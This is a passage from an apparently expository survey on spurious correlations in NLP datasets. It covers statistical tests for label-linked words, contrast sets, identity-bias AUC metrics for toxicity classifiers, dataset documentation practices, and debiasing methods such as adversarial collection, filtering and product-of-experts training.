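Gardner and colleagues tested whether such words affected models. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. They gave a trained model one word at a time, with the other sentence left empty, and recorded the probability it assigned to that label.

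| Training data and model | Label | Extra probability for high-z words |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, ALBERT | Entailment | 14.7 points |
| SNLI, ALBERT | Neutral | 7.9 points |
| SNLI, ALBERT | Contradiction | 12.5 points |
| RTE, RoBERTa | Entailment | 2.2 points |

RTE, an NLI dataset, is about a hundredth the size of SNLI, which may explain the smaller effect. Gardner and colleagues warn that a single word is a very unnatural input and that a model may treat the same word differently in a full sentence.

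The z-test assumes that occurrences are independent. Gardner and colleagues counted a word twice if it appeared twice in one example, and one worker may have used a favourite phrase hundreds of times, so some z values are too high. The test also cannot distinguish a genuine link between a word and a label from a spurious one, so it would flag "delicious" in restaurant reviews even though the word does express a positive opinion.

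A small dataset can pass the test because it is small. With 100 occurrences, a word in a three-label dataset must appear with one label about 57% of the time to cross the threshold. With 1,000 occurrences the figure is 41%, and with 10,000 it is 36%. When Gardner and colleagues ran the test on a random quarter of SNLI, it flagged many fewer words, although the workers' habits were the same.

The same caution applies to *CKBP v2* (Fang, Do and colleagues, 2023), which tested about 5,000 statements that experts had labelled as plausible or implausible common sense. About 22% were plausible, so the researchers set p₀ to each label's overall share instead of one half. The test flagged 83 of 3,852 words, which they describe as relatively few. But a word that occurred 100 times would have needed about 41 of those occurrences in plausible statements, nearly twice the normal rate, before the test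 could flag it.

### Editing the examples

To make a contrast set, someone who knows the task slightly changes ordinary test examples and labels the new versions. For example, they might change "the plot was amazing" to "the plot was far from amazing". A model that relies on "amazing" will get the second version wrong. Matt Gardner and colleagues introduced the method in 2020 and counted how often a model was right about both the original and all its edited versions.

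Edited examples can contain clues of their own. Suppose 80% of the reviews that mention pizza are positive, and editors reverse the labels of a share s of them at random while keeping the word "pizza". The positive share becomes 0.8(1 − s) + 0.2s. Reversing half the labels brings it to 50% and removes the clue, but reversing all of them brings it to 20%, so "pizza" predicts a negative label as strongly as it used to predict a positive one.

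Gardner and colleagues found both patterns in existing contrast sets. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about paragraphs, the label had changed in 43% of the edited examples that contained any given typical word, and almost none of the words in the edited questions had a detectable link to the answer. In IMDb, a dataset of film reviews, every edit had reversed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many words linked to the label as the originals. Counting only the cases where a model gets both versions right reduces the problem, because a word that appears in both versions cannot predict two opposite labels.

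Editors can test only the clues they alter, and careful editing takes time. To test for group bias, researchers can automate the edits by putting the names of different groups into the same sentence. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) used 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, made from templates and 50 identity terms. The sentences are simple enough that the correct label is obvious whichever term they contain, so the test doesn't depend on annotators' judgement.

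The simplicity of templates is also their main weakness. They miss indirect references such as "same-sex marriage", and they don't resemble most online comments. Swapping terms in real comments would give more variety, but it can change the meaning. An insult that relies on a stereotype about one group may make no sense when applied to another.

### Comparing errors between groups

The simplest group metric is the gap in false positive rates. When there are many groups, researchers can combine the gaps into one number. The false positive equality difference, one of the measures in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, adds up the absolute differences between each group's rate and the overall rate.

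Such gaps depend on the score at which a system starts to flag texts. Take a classifier that gives these scores to eight texts:

| | Harmless texts | Toxic texts |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that mention the group | 0.50, 0.75 | 0.85, 0.90 |
| Other texts | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.70, 0.80 |

With a cut-off of 0.60, the false positive rate is 50% for texts that mention the group and zero for the others. Lowering the cut-off to 0.40 raises the rate to 100% for texts that mention the group and leaves it at zero for the others. With a cut-off of 0.78, the rate is zero for both, but the classifier misses one toxic text that doesn't mention the group.

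Borkan and colleagues therefore use measures that need no cut-off. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect ordering, and 0.5 is chance. They calculate it in three ways for each group:

- **Subgroup AUC** compares harmless and toxic texts that both mention the group. In the example it is 1.
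- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) compares harmless texts that mention the group with toxic texts that don't. In the example it is 0.75, because the harmless text with a score of 0.75 ranks above the toxic text with 0.70. A low value warns of false positives for the group.
- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) compares toxic texts that mention the group with harmless texts that don't. In the example it is 1. A low value warns that the classifier will miss toxic texts about the group.

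All three metrics can be close to 1 even if the classifier gives harmless texts that mention a group higher scores than other harmless texts. To detect this, Borkan and colleagues add the average equality gap. For harmless texts, this gap is the probability that a randomly chosen text mentioning the group scores higher than a randomly chosen text that doesn't, minus one half. It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 means no overall shift. They calculate a second gap for toxic texts in the same way.

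The metrics were tried on two versions of Perspective, the later of which was built to reduce bias around identity words. The table gives results on the template sentences.

| Term | BPSN AUC, first version | BPSN AUC, later version | Gap for harmless texts, first version | Gap for harmless texts, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
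| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| straight | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.26 | −0.17 |

In the first version, a harmless sentence with "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more than half the time. Subgroup AUC for the word was 0.98, so a developer who looked only at sentences containing it would have found almost nothing wrong. The later version ranked most of these pairs correctly, but harmless sentences with "gay" or "homosexual" still almost always scored higher than other harmless sentences.

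Borkan and colleagues also collected 1.8 million real comments and had annotators mark the groups mentioned in 450,000 of them. Both versions did worse on these comments than on the templates, and the later version improved mainly on short ones. Annotators had labelled 28% of the comments about homosexual people as toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Some of the same researchers had earlier proposed a metric called pinned AUC, which gave distorted results when groups differed in this way. The three newer AUCs avoid this problem because they don't depend on how many toxic and harmless texts a group has.

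Even together, the five measures can't detect that a group's scores are more spread out than other texts' scores if the averages are the same and the scores of harmless and toxic texts don't overlap.

### When the reference labels are biased

All of these metrics compare scores with labels. Borkan and colleagues assume that the labels are reliable, but acknowledge that this is not always true. They reduce the risk by using templates and collecting many judgments for each comment, but more judgments cannot correct a misreading that most annotators share.

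If annotators misread harmless texts as toxic, a classifier that reproduced their labels exactly would still score 1 on every AUC. A better classifier that recognised those texts as harmless would appear to miss toxic ones.

A test can also miss errors because of how it groups texts. Borkan and colleagues grouped comments by the people mentioned, not by the writer's dialect, so researchers cannot use their data to measure errors on African American English (AAE). To do that, they need to know which texts are in the dialect and have people who understand it label them. Relabelling a few hundred texts this way would give a rough estimate of how wrong the original labels are.

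### Finding clues automatically

Most of these tests require someone to decide in advance which words, edits or groups to examine. *UNMASK*, from August 2026, hands much of that work to language models. Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to classifiers trained on MultiNLI and on Civil Comments, in five steps:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, each with a line of Python code that detects it.
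2. The system repairs faulty code and removes duplicates. For MultiNLI, this reduced 625 suggestions to 172.
3. A statistical test looks for links between patterns and labels in one part of the data, then repeats the test on another part. The ten highest-ranking patterns go forward.
4. A quick screening drops patterns that the classifier doesn't seem to rely on.
5. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, the pattern counts as a shortcut.

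On MultiNLI, removing an overlap of more than two words between premise and hypothesis lowered the probability of entailment by 15.0 points. Removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.9 points. On Civil Comments, removing terms for sexual orientation lowered the probability of toxicity predicted by BERT by 49.4 points.

The system had no access to the identities that annotators had marked in Civil Comments, but its ten patterns for the dataset covered six of the eight, missing only "male" and "female". The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults and covered none of the eight identities. One run on MultiNLI cost about $9.54 in language model fees.

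The fifth step can go wrong if the rewriting changes the correct label. A human reviewer checked 100 rewrites that the system had accepted and found that 94 kept their label. The error rate was 10% for MultiNLI and 2% for Civil Comments. If 10% of the edits really turned a contradiction into something else, even a perfect classifier's average probability of contradiction could fall by up to 10 points, more than the measured effect of negation. The five MultiNLI errors were borderline, such as changing "never" to "rarely", so the true distortion is probably smaller. Still, the modest effects on MultiNLI are less certain than the large ones on Civil Comments.

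A negative result can also be uncertain. BERT and RoBERTa both seemed unaffected by the combination of "always" or "every" with "never" or "no", but the test had only 27 rewritten examples, and the average fall was 7.4 points, about the same as for negation. The researchers estimated that the test had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava ran the system on film reviews, where words such as "excellent" and "terrible" are strongly linked to the label. None of the 13 patterns they could test on BERT counted as a shortcut, and the average change in probability was below 1 point. The rewritten reviews had to express the same sentiment in other words, so the test shows that BERT did not depend on a few particular words. They take the result as confirmation that the method can separate real evidence from spurious clues,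 but this explanation is simpler.

The largest effect on Civil Comments, 66.8 points, came from words such as "idiot" and "stupid". An insult is often a good reason to call a comment toxic, so a person still has to decide which patterns are spurious. The system also removes several patterns at once when they occur together, which can make each one look more influential than it is.

*UNMASK* can also search preference data, though Ravuru and Srivastava tested no reward model in that experiment. In the safety questions of RewardBench 2, apologetic refusals appeared only in preferred responses. In the questions about following precise instructions, none of 95 suggested patterns passed the statistical test. Those questions may have no surface clues, or they may have clues that the system cannot express. A pattern must fit into one line of code, which suits word lists, lengths and formatting but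 not a writer's style or the subject of a text.

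## Recording how a dataset was made

The texts and labels in a dataset don't always show why a label is more common in one group's texts. In the earlier example of tweets in African American English (AAE), a keyword search that missed half of the harmless tweets raised the share labeled toxic from 10% to 18%, although every label was correct. Annotators who wrongly marked one in eleven harmless AAE tweets as toxic would also raise that share to 18%, even in a representative sample.

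People who know the dialect could find the annotators' mistakes by relabeling the tweets, but to find the missing tweets they would need another sample for comparison, or a record of how the collectors searched and what they discarded. The data doesn't directly show what instructions workers were given, either. Readers can see from SNLI's sentences that "There" predicts entailment, but not that every worker had seen an example beginning with that word.

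### Data statements and datasheets

Two proposals from 2018 would have dataset creators record how their datasets were made. Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, propose a structured description of the texts, the people who produced them and the people who annotated them. The full version would accompany the dataset, and later papers using it would include a summary of 60 to 100 words.

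In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues propose documenting datasets the way the electronics industry documents components, each of which comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and recommended uses. Dataset creators would answer a set of questions that apply to any kind of data and cover everything from why the dataset was created to how it is maintained. The paper opposes automating the answers, because the task is meant to make creators think about their decisions, and it recommends that they read many of the questions before collecting any data.

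The table lists the parts of each proposal that bear on the sources of bias covered so far.

| Source of bias | Data statement | Datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for texts and discarding them | Reasons for selecting the texts | The larger set behind a sample, the sampling strategy, and whether the creators kept the raw data |
| Who wrote the texts | Language variety; writers' age, gender, race, native language and social class; number of writers | Which groups the dataset identifies, and how large each one is |
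| Who labelled the texts | The same personal details for annotators, plus relevant training | Who took part in the collection, and their pay |
| How they labelled the texts | No separate field | Procedures for collecting, cleaning and labelling the data |
| Reusing older datasets | Data statements for the earlier datasets | Whether the dataset relies on outside sources |

Neither proposal explicitly lists the annotators' instructions, worked examples or labelling form among the details to record, although all of these can change the data. A creator could describe them under the datasheet's questions about procedures, but could also just name a crowdsourcing website. The data statement covers annotators' native language but not their dialect, so a reader could not tell from the answer "English" whether they could read AAE.

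### A data statement for the football tweets

For example, Bender and Friedman wrote a data statement for the tweets that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy had collected and the tweets that Waseem later asked activists to label. They based it on conversations with Waseem in 2018, about two years after the datasets came out.

The statement lists all 17 search terms and reports that the first suggestions came from feminist Facebook groups. It also reports that the collectors downloaded the timelines of some prolific users. For the 1,065 crowdworkers, it records only where they lived, which was mostly Europe, South America and North America. It describes the 16 activists in much more detail. Eleven described themselves as white European and none as Black. Only one listed English as a native language, and that person also listed Danish.

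These details suggest that the activists may have been unfamiliar with AAE, which is another possible reason the classifier trained on their labels flagged black-aligned tweets more often than white-aligned ones. The data statement isn't enough to settle this, but a researcher could test it by having people who know the dialect relabel the same tweets.

The statement also omits two serious flaws. It names an Australian cooking show and people who deny being sexist as the main subjects of the sexist tweets, but doesn't mention football. It also reports that the tweets came from more than 1,500 accounts, but not that a single account wrote about 99% of the racist ones. Wiegand and colleagues found both problems by analysing the tweets themselves, so a written record does not replace testing the data. This statement would have been more useful if it had included the share of tweets from the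 most prolific accounts.

### What NLP papers report

Kunilovskaya and colleagues measured how often researchers publish this kind of information. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers at six major NLP venues for 34 terms such as "crowdworker" and "human evaluation". Of the 1,995 papers this returned, 1,603 described human annotation that they could analyse. One paper can describe several annotation projects with different people and instructions, so they counted each project as a separate task, for a total of 2,667.

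A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each paper and filled in 26 categories, including the annotators' training and pay. To check the model, 12 researchers coded 72 tasks from 41 other papers by hand, with at least two people on each paper, and then resolved their disagreements. The model matched the agreed answers 79.9% of the time, while two people working separately matched each other 79.2% of the time. These figures are not quite comparable, because agreed answers contain fewer mistakes than one person's. The model matched individual people's answers 74.8% of the time.

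The table shows the share of tasks for which papers gave each detail. The figures for the two periods and some of the totals are calculated from the study's published counts.

| Detail | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| How researchers recruited the annotators | 86.9% | 91.7% | 90.4% |
| Number of annotators per item | 68.9% | 63.2% | 64.8% |
| Total number of annotators | 49.5% | 68.4% | 63.0% |
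| Whether annotators received pay | 37.5% | 63.3% | 55.9% |
| Guidelines that others could use | 20.1% | 39.8% | 34.1% |
| Language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% | 24.0% |
| Annotator training | 12.9% | 21.0% | 18.7% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% | 6.2% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% | 5.4% |

Papers usually report where the annotators came from but not whether they were prepared for the work. For about two thirds of the tasks, readers can't check whether the instructions suggested a pattern or tied a word to a label. For about three quarters, readers can't tell how well the annotators spoke the language.

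The study also gives a high figure for expertise, 86.5%, but this includes tasks that the model judged to need no special knowledge, which make up about 40% of the total. Papers stated a level of expertise for only about 47% of tasks. Judging whether a tweet is offensive takes special knowledge if the tweet is in a dialect the annotator doesn't speak, even though it may look like a task for any English speaker.

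Annotators' background matters most in work on subjects such as hate speech, sentiment and humour. Papers on these subjects reported annotators' language proficiency slightly more often than other papers, but their reporting was not better overall. The purpose of the annotation made a larger difference, as researchers building a dataset described their methods more fully than those asking people to judge a model's output.

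### The effect of a checklist

In 2022, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body, introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data, annotation and ethics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested whether reporting improved as a result. They scored each task by dividing the number of details reported by the number that applied. For example, agreement between annotators doesn't apply if only one person labelled each item.

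Scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, were modestly above that trend in 2022, and then rose more slowly. The researchers found no evidence that the checklist had caused a substantial immediate improvement, so most of the gains in the table could have happened without it. Scores also levelled off among papers that created datasets, so the growing number of papers that evaluate models does not fully explain the slowdown.

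This is weak evidence that the checklist failed. The comparison covers only four years on each side, and different conferences adopted the checklist at different times. Another large conference, NeurIPS, had introduced a similar checklist in 2021, so some authors may have changed their habits early. Scores at the three largest ACL venues also became more alike after 2022, as they would if the checklist mainly helped the lower-scoring venues catch up.

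### Limits of the reporting study

Two people agreed only 66% of the time on whether a paper had released usable guidelines, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33, and the model's alpha was 0.43, so the 34.1% figure is rough. The model also chose the right type of recruitment for only 59% of the tasks used to check it. Some of these errors would not affect the 90.4% figure, because recruitment still counts as reported if the model confuses students with crowdworkers.

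The keyword search may have favoured papers that describe their annotation prominently, so the rates could be too high for the field as a whole. The researchers compared their collection with a random sample of 3,000 papers. Among the categories that differed significantly, the difference averaged about 5 percentage points and reached 18, with no consistent direction. They also warn that leaving a practice out of a paper is not evidence of bad practice, because a team may have trained its annotators without mentioning it.

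Apart from filtering after annotation, none of the 26 categories concerns how researchers found their texts or which ones they left out, so the study provides little evidence about the information needed to detect selection. *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review* (Vidgen and Derczynski, 2020) examined 63 public datasets of abusive language, partly using the fields of a data statement. It cites an earlier review by Schmidt and Wiegand, which found that papers often described sampling inadequately, even though sampling is crucial for understanding a dataset's biases.

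### Annotators behind preference data

Companies that sell language models often publish much less about how their datasets were made. Mire and colleagues note that outsiders know little about who annotates most of the data used for reward models. The information they have comes from the documentation of some open datasets, companies' technical reports and general surveys of crowd work.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclosed about their main models, including the instructions they gave to people who produced training data. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Both the questions and the companies had changed, so the drop doesn't directly measure growing secrecy, though some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to publish. Training data was among the subjects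 companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, which suggests that a company can disclose far more than most do. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and four others averaged 36.

Laws could make some disclosure compulsory. The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act both regulate developers of such models. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than those that had not. Most of the difference came from information about how people may use the models, so the higher scores are weak evidence that signatories disclose more about annotators.

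*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), an academic project, shows how much a preference dataset can record. The researchers used Prolific, a website for paid research, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants first answered questions about their background and what they wanted from a language model. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the responses. Each rating is linked to the rater's profile, which is identified by a code instead of a name. The researchers also published the collection dates, the pay (£9 an hour) and a data statement.

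These records let other researchers check whether groups of annotators preferred different responses, which they couldn't do with only a list of preferred and rejected responses from anonymous annotators. The records also document choices that affect spurious correlations, such as the team's instruction that the models write no more than 50 words, which was meant partly to keep length from influencing the ratings. Anyone who trains a reward model on PRISM therefore knows that the dataset contains few long answers.

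Kirk and colleagues report that participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated, and that all of them spoke English. Good documentation does not correct this imbalance, but it lets users of the dataset see it and give more weight to underrepresented groups, at least where the dataset has enough ratings from those groups.

### Privacy, cost and missing evidence

Detailed profiles can expose annotators. In the data statement for the hate speech tweets, only one of the 16 activists is South Asian and only one is a native speaker of Swedish, so someone who knew the group might recognise them. Bender and Friedman suggest giving ranges instead of exact values and asking annotators for permission. Kunilovskaya and colleagues want more reporting of age, gender and political orientation in research on subjective language, but they also warn against collecting sensitive details that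 a project doesn't need.

For dialect bias, recording whether annotators know AAE may be more useful than recording their race. It would be a better indicator of their ability to label AAE and would reveal less about them.

Bender and Friedman estimate that writing the documentation takes two to three hours once the information is available, but gathering that information from hundreds of annotators takes longer and may require approval from an ethics board. *Datasheets for Datasets* acknowledges that a datasheet could create legal risks for companies or accidentally reveal proprietary information. Product teams tended to avoid its questions about law and ethics when these were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections.

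Compulsory documentation could also have side effects. Bender and Friedman imagine a future in which conferences reject papers without a complete data statement. In this scenario, researchers from regions with little experience of the system are at a disadvantage, and others reuse existing datasets, whose statements they can copy, instead of creating new ones. A rule meant to reduce bias would then keep older datasets and their flaws in use. Bender and Friedman recommend mentoring for authors and a period of voluntary use before anyone sets a standard.

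The most serious objection is that none of these studies tested whether documentation reduces bias. Bender and Friedman concede that they could not demonstrate the benefits of data statements in advance, and describe them as infrastructure for dealing with bias, not as a solution. Kunilovskaya and colleagues measured how much papers report, not whether better-documented datasets have fewer faults. A proper test would compare similar datasets made with and without these records, then compare the errors of models trained on them.

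Better evidence supports the narrower claim that records help people find the cause of a bias they have already noticed. Bender and Friedman describe a system that rated reviews of Mexican restaurants too negatively. Its word representations came from general web text, where "Mexican" often appears near negative words, and knowing that source was key to explaining the error. The explanation did not correct the ratings, but it showed which part of the system needed changing.

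## Repairing a dataset, and the limits of repair

Researchers can try to remove a spurious correlation while they collect the data, by changing the finished dataset, or by changing how a model trains on it. During collection, they can show annotators more varied examples and divide the work among more people. These steps reduce patterns that come from one set of instructions or one writer, but not habits that most annotators share. Adding data from a second source can introduce a new spurious correlation. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows this with chest X-rays from different hospitals.

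### Asking annotators to fool a model

In adversarial data collection, annotators try to write examples that a trained model gets wrong. If the model has already learned to associate "not" with contradiction, an annotator can't make it err by writing another contradiction that contains "not".

In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues used this method to build the ANLI dataset. An annotator received a passage and a label, wrote a hypothesis and immediately saw the model's prediction. If the model was right, the annotator tried again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later rounds. An example that fooled the model could enter the test set only if at least two other people confirmed its label. After each round, the team trained a stronger model on the new data and started again. Confirmed model errors made up 18.3% of the examples in the first round and 8.6% in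 the third.

RoBERTa, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, scored 31.1% on ANLI's test set, slightly below chance. Adding FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, to the training data raised this only to 32.8%, but adding ANLI's training data as well raised it to 53.7%. Accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI hardly changed. The model trained on all four datasets scored 49.7% on examples by annotators whose work appeared only in the test set, so some of the gain probably came from learning particular writers' habits.

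ANLI's training and test examples came from the same procedure, so the gain may not carry over to ordinary text. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues tested this with a randomised experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021). They had 741 crowdworkers write questions about short Wikipedia passages. Some earned a bonus for each question that fooled BERT, some for each that fooled a similar model, ELECTRA, and the rest wrote questions without a model. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions, about 11,300 from each source in the BERT comparison.

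The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the correct answer exactly, averaged over three adversarial test sets and 12 other datasets.

| Training questions | BERT, adversarial tests | BERT, other datasets | RoBERTa, adversarial tests | RoBERTa, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 16.9 | 23.4 | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| Random sample of those written to fool BERT | 19.5 | 30.2 | 33.5 | 42.6 |
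| Written without a model | 17.7 | 33.2 | 24.3 | 43.9 |

Training on adversarial questions clearly helped RoBERTa on adversarial tests, but training on ordinary questions worked better for the other datasets. For BERT, the advantage of ordinary questions was statistically significant on 9 of the 12. Keeping only the questions that had fooled BERT made the results even worse.

One likely reason is that the bonus changed what people asked about. In samples of equal size, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of the questions that fooled BERT. Workers may have noticed that BERT was good at finding dates and asked about other things. A question with a wrong answer key also counts as fooling the model, and other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions.

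Adversarial questions did less harm when added to existing data. RoBERTa averaged 46.6 on the other datasets after training on 23,100 existing questions alone. Adding the random sample of adversarial questions raised the average to 47.0, and adding ordinary questions raised it to 47.7. Adding only the questions that had fooled BERT lowered it to 42.2.

### Deleting easy examples

Once a dataset is finished, researchers can delete the examples that seem to contain spurious clues to the label. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to choose them. AFLite repeatedly trains simple classifiers on parts of the data and deletes the examples that most of them get right. DataMaps records a model's confidence in each example's correct label during training, so that researchers can keep only the examples on which that confidence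 was low or unstable.

Deleting examples can reverse a clue. Suppose an NLI dataset has 300 hypotheses with the word "no", and 200 of them are contradictions.

| Hypotheses with "no" | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| After deleting every contradiction with "no" | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| After deleting 150 of those contradictions | 50 | 50 | 50 |

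If the researcher deletes all 200, "no" becomes a perfect sign that the label is not contradiction. Deleting 150 balances "no" across the labels, but it also removes the other words in those 150 hypotheses. If many of them contained the word "people", it would become a clue to the other two labels.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that filtering has a lasting effect. When researchers released HellaSWAG, a filtered test of common sense, the best model scored 47%, but within a year or two a larger one reached 93%. On a similar dataset, SWAG, scores rose from 59% to 86%. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that larger models find subtler correlations that the filter missed. Larger models may also be better at the task itself, and the scores alone don't distinguish between the two explanations.

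### Adding edited counterparts

Instead of deleting an example, researchers can add a slightly altered copy with a different label. Kaushik and colleagues report that in their earlier work, crowdworkers edited texts this way, and models trained on the edited texts did better on data from other sources.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, from December 2025, automates the editing. It starts with two-word phrases that strongly predict a label in SNLI, such as "nobody is". For hypotheses containing these phrases, GPT-5 mini slightly edited the premise to change the label, leaving the hypothesis as it was. For example, moving two boys on a trampoline indoors turned "The boys are outside" from an entailment into a contradiction. Both GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then had to approve each new pair.

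The study further trained a small NLI model, ELECTRA-Small, on only the selected examples and their counterparts. In a second version, it mixed these with an equal number of ordinary SNLI examples, drawn afresh for each pass through the data. Consistency is the share of test pairs in which the model labelled both the original and its counterpart correctly.

| Training | Accuracy on SNLI | Consistency |
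|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Then originals and counterparts only | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| Then originals and counterparts mixed with ordinary SNLI | 88.4% | 81.0% |

Mixing in ordinary examples avoided most of the loss on SNLI. But the study did not test the models on any other dataset, and the same pipeline generated the counterparts for both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning how GPT-5 mini edits a premise. The checkers also assumed that anything a premise leaves out is absent from the scene. Under that rule, a hypothesis that mentions a dog is a contradiction if the premise doesn't mention one, but many people would call it neutral.

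The repaired data also still contains a clue to the label. Each contradiction has an edited copy that is an entailment, so a hypothesis with "nobody is" was a contradiction half the time and an entailment the other half. The study treats 50% accuracy as chance, but NLI has three labels, so chance is a third. A model given only "nobody is" could rule out neutral and be right half the time. Counterparts with all three labels would remove this clue.

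### Giving easy examples less influence

Researchers can also leave the data as it is and change the training. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a deliberately limited model that sees only the suspected clue. They then train the main model in combination with it, using a formula known as a product of experts. If p is the main model's probabilities for the labels and b the clue-only model's, the combined probabilities are

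softmax(log p + log b),

which means multiplying the two probabilities for each label and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Training penalises errors in the combined prediction but adjusts only the main model, which then works alone on new data.

Suppose the clue-only model, given an input containing "not", assigns a probability of 0.8 to contradiction and 0.1 to each other label. The main model has learned nothing yet and assigns one third to each label, so the combined probabilities are also 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The correction to the main model's score for the correct label is proportional to one minus that label's combined probability.

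| Correct label | Correction in ordinary training | Correction with the product |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, as "not" suggests | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Entailment, against the clue | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The main model therefore learns little from examples that "not" already explains and more from the exceptions.

The formula assumes that the clue and the rest of the text are independent once the label is known. Clark and colleagues built a dataset that broke this assumption by adding a marker that showed when the clue was unreliable. The main model learned to cancel out the clue-only model's prediction when the marker appeared. On test data where the clue was random, it gave the label suggested by the clue an average probability of 22.5%, compared with about 33% for an unbiased model. In a second version of the method, the main model also learns how much weight to give the clue in each example, which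 raised the average to 34.5%.

A simpler approach weights each example by how well the clue predicts its label. Suppose the clue-only model gives contradiction a probability of 0.90 and each other label 0.05. The table compares three weighting formulas, without the small smoothing terms that some of them use.

| Weight | If the label is contradiction | If the label is entailment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − b, for the correct label | 0.10 | 0.95 |
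| 1 / b, for the correct label | 1.11 | 20 |
| 1 / b^1.5, for the clue-only model's favourite label | 1.17 | 1.17 |

Clark and colleagues used the first formula for comparison. The third comes from *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, published in April 2026. Despite the title, its method is a form of weighting, not a product of experts. It also gives exceptions to the clue no more weight than examples that fit it, although the exceptions teach a model not to rely on the clue.

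The study reports that weighting lowered ELECTRA-Small's accuracy on SNLI from 89.30% to 89.10% and its agreement with a clue-only model from 49.85% to 45.00%. A perfect model would agree with the clue-only model whenever the clue-only model was right, so lower agreement isn't always better. The study gives the clue-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another. The first figure cannot apply here, because two models that are right 89.1% and 57.7% of the time must agree on at least 46.8% of examples, which is above the reported 45.00%. If the second is correct, the agreement is close to what a perfect model would have, but the clue-only model was then much weaker than others trained on SNLI and probably missed many clues. On 150 test examples with negation and overlapping words, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, or about six examples. The study reports no results on another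 NLI dataset.

### Do the gains carry over?

*Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2019) tests the second weighting formula on several datasets. Annotators wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and MultiNLI, but in SICK and JOCI they only judged pairs that came from a largely automatic process. The results below use the most cautious of the paper's weightings.

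| Training data | Test data | Ordinary training | Weighted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 87.0% | 83.6% |
| SNLI | MultiNLI | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| SNLI | SICK | 52.1% | 53.5% |
| SNLI | JOCI | 45.6% | 47.8% |
| MultiNLI | MultiNLI | 76.2% | 71.5% |
| MultiNLI | SNLI | 68.5% | 64.2% |
| MultiNLI | SICK | 56.7% | 58.4% |
| MultiNLI | JOCI | 41.2% | 48.8% |

Weighting lowered accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI and raised it on SICK and JOCI. Accuracy rose on SICK even though the clues in SNLI and MultiNLI also helped to predict SICK's labels. The gains were mostly small, except where the clues in MultiNLI had predicted the wrong labels in JOCI. The strongest versions of the weighting overcorrected. After them, a hypothesis-only model did slightly worse than chance on SNLI, which means that the clues had begun to predict the wrong labels there.

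Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, found a similar pattern with another method. They trained a classifier to predict the label from the main model's internal representation of the hypothesis, and trained the main model to make that classifier fail. After training on SNLI, the model did better than an ordinary one on 9 of 12 other test sets, but eight of those gains were below two percentage points, and accuracy on SNLI fell by up to 2.3 points. They also chose the settings for each test set using labelled examples from that test set's own dataset, which a developer working with new data would not have.

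A developer who compares repairs only on the original test set will therefore tend to reject the ones that work. Testing for a single clue is also not enough, because a model can replace one shortcut with another. In one case, a penalty on length made a language model overconfident.

### The case against balancing

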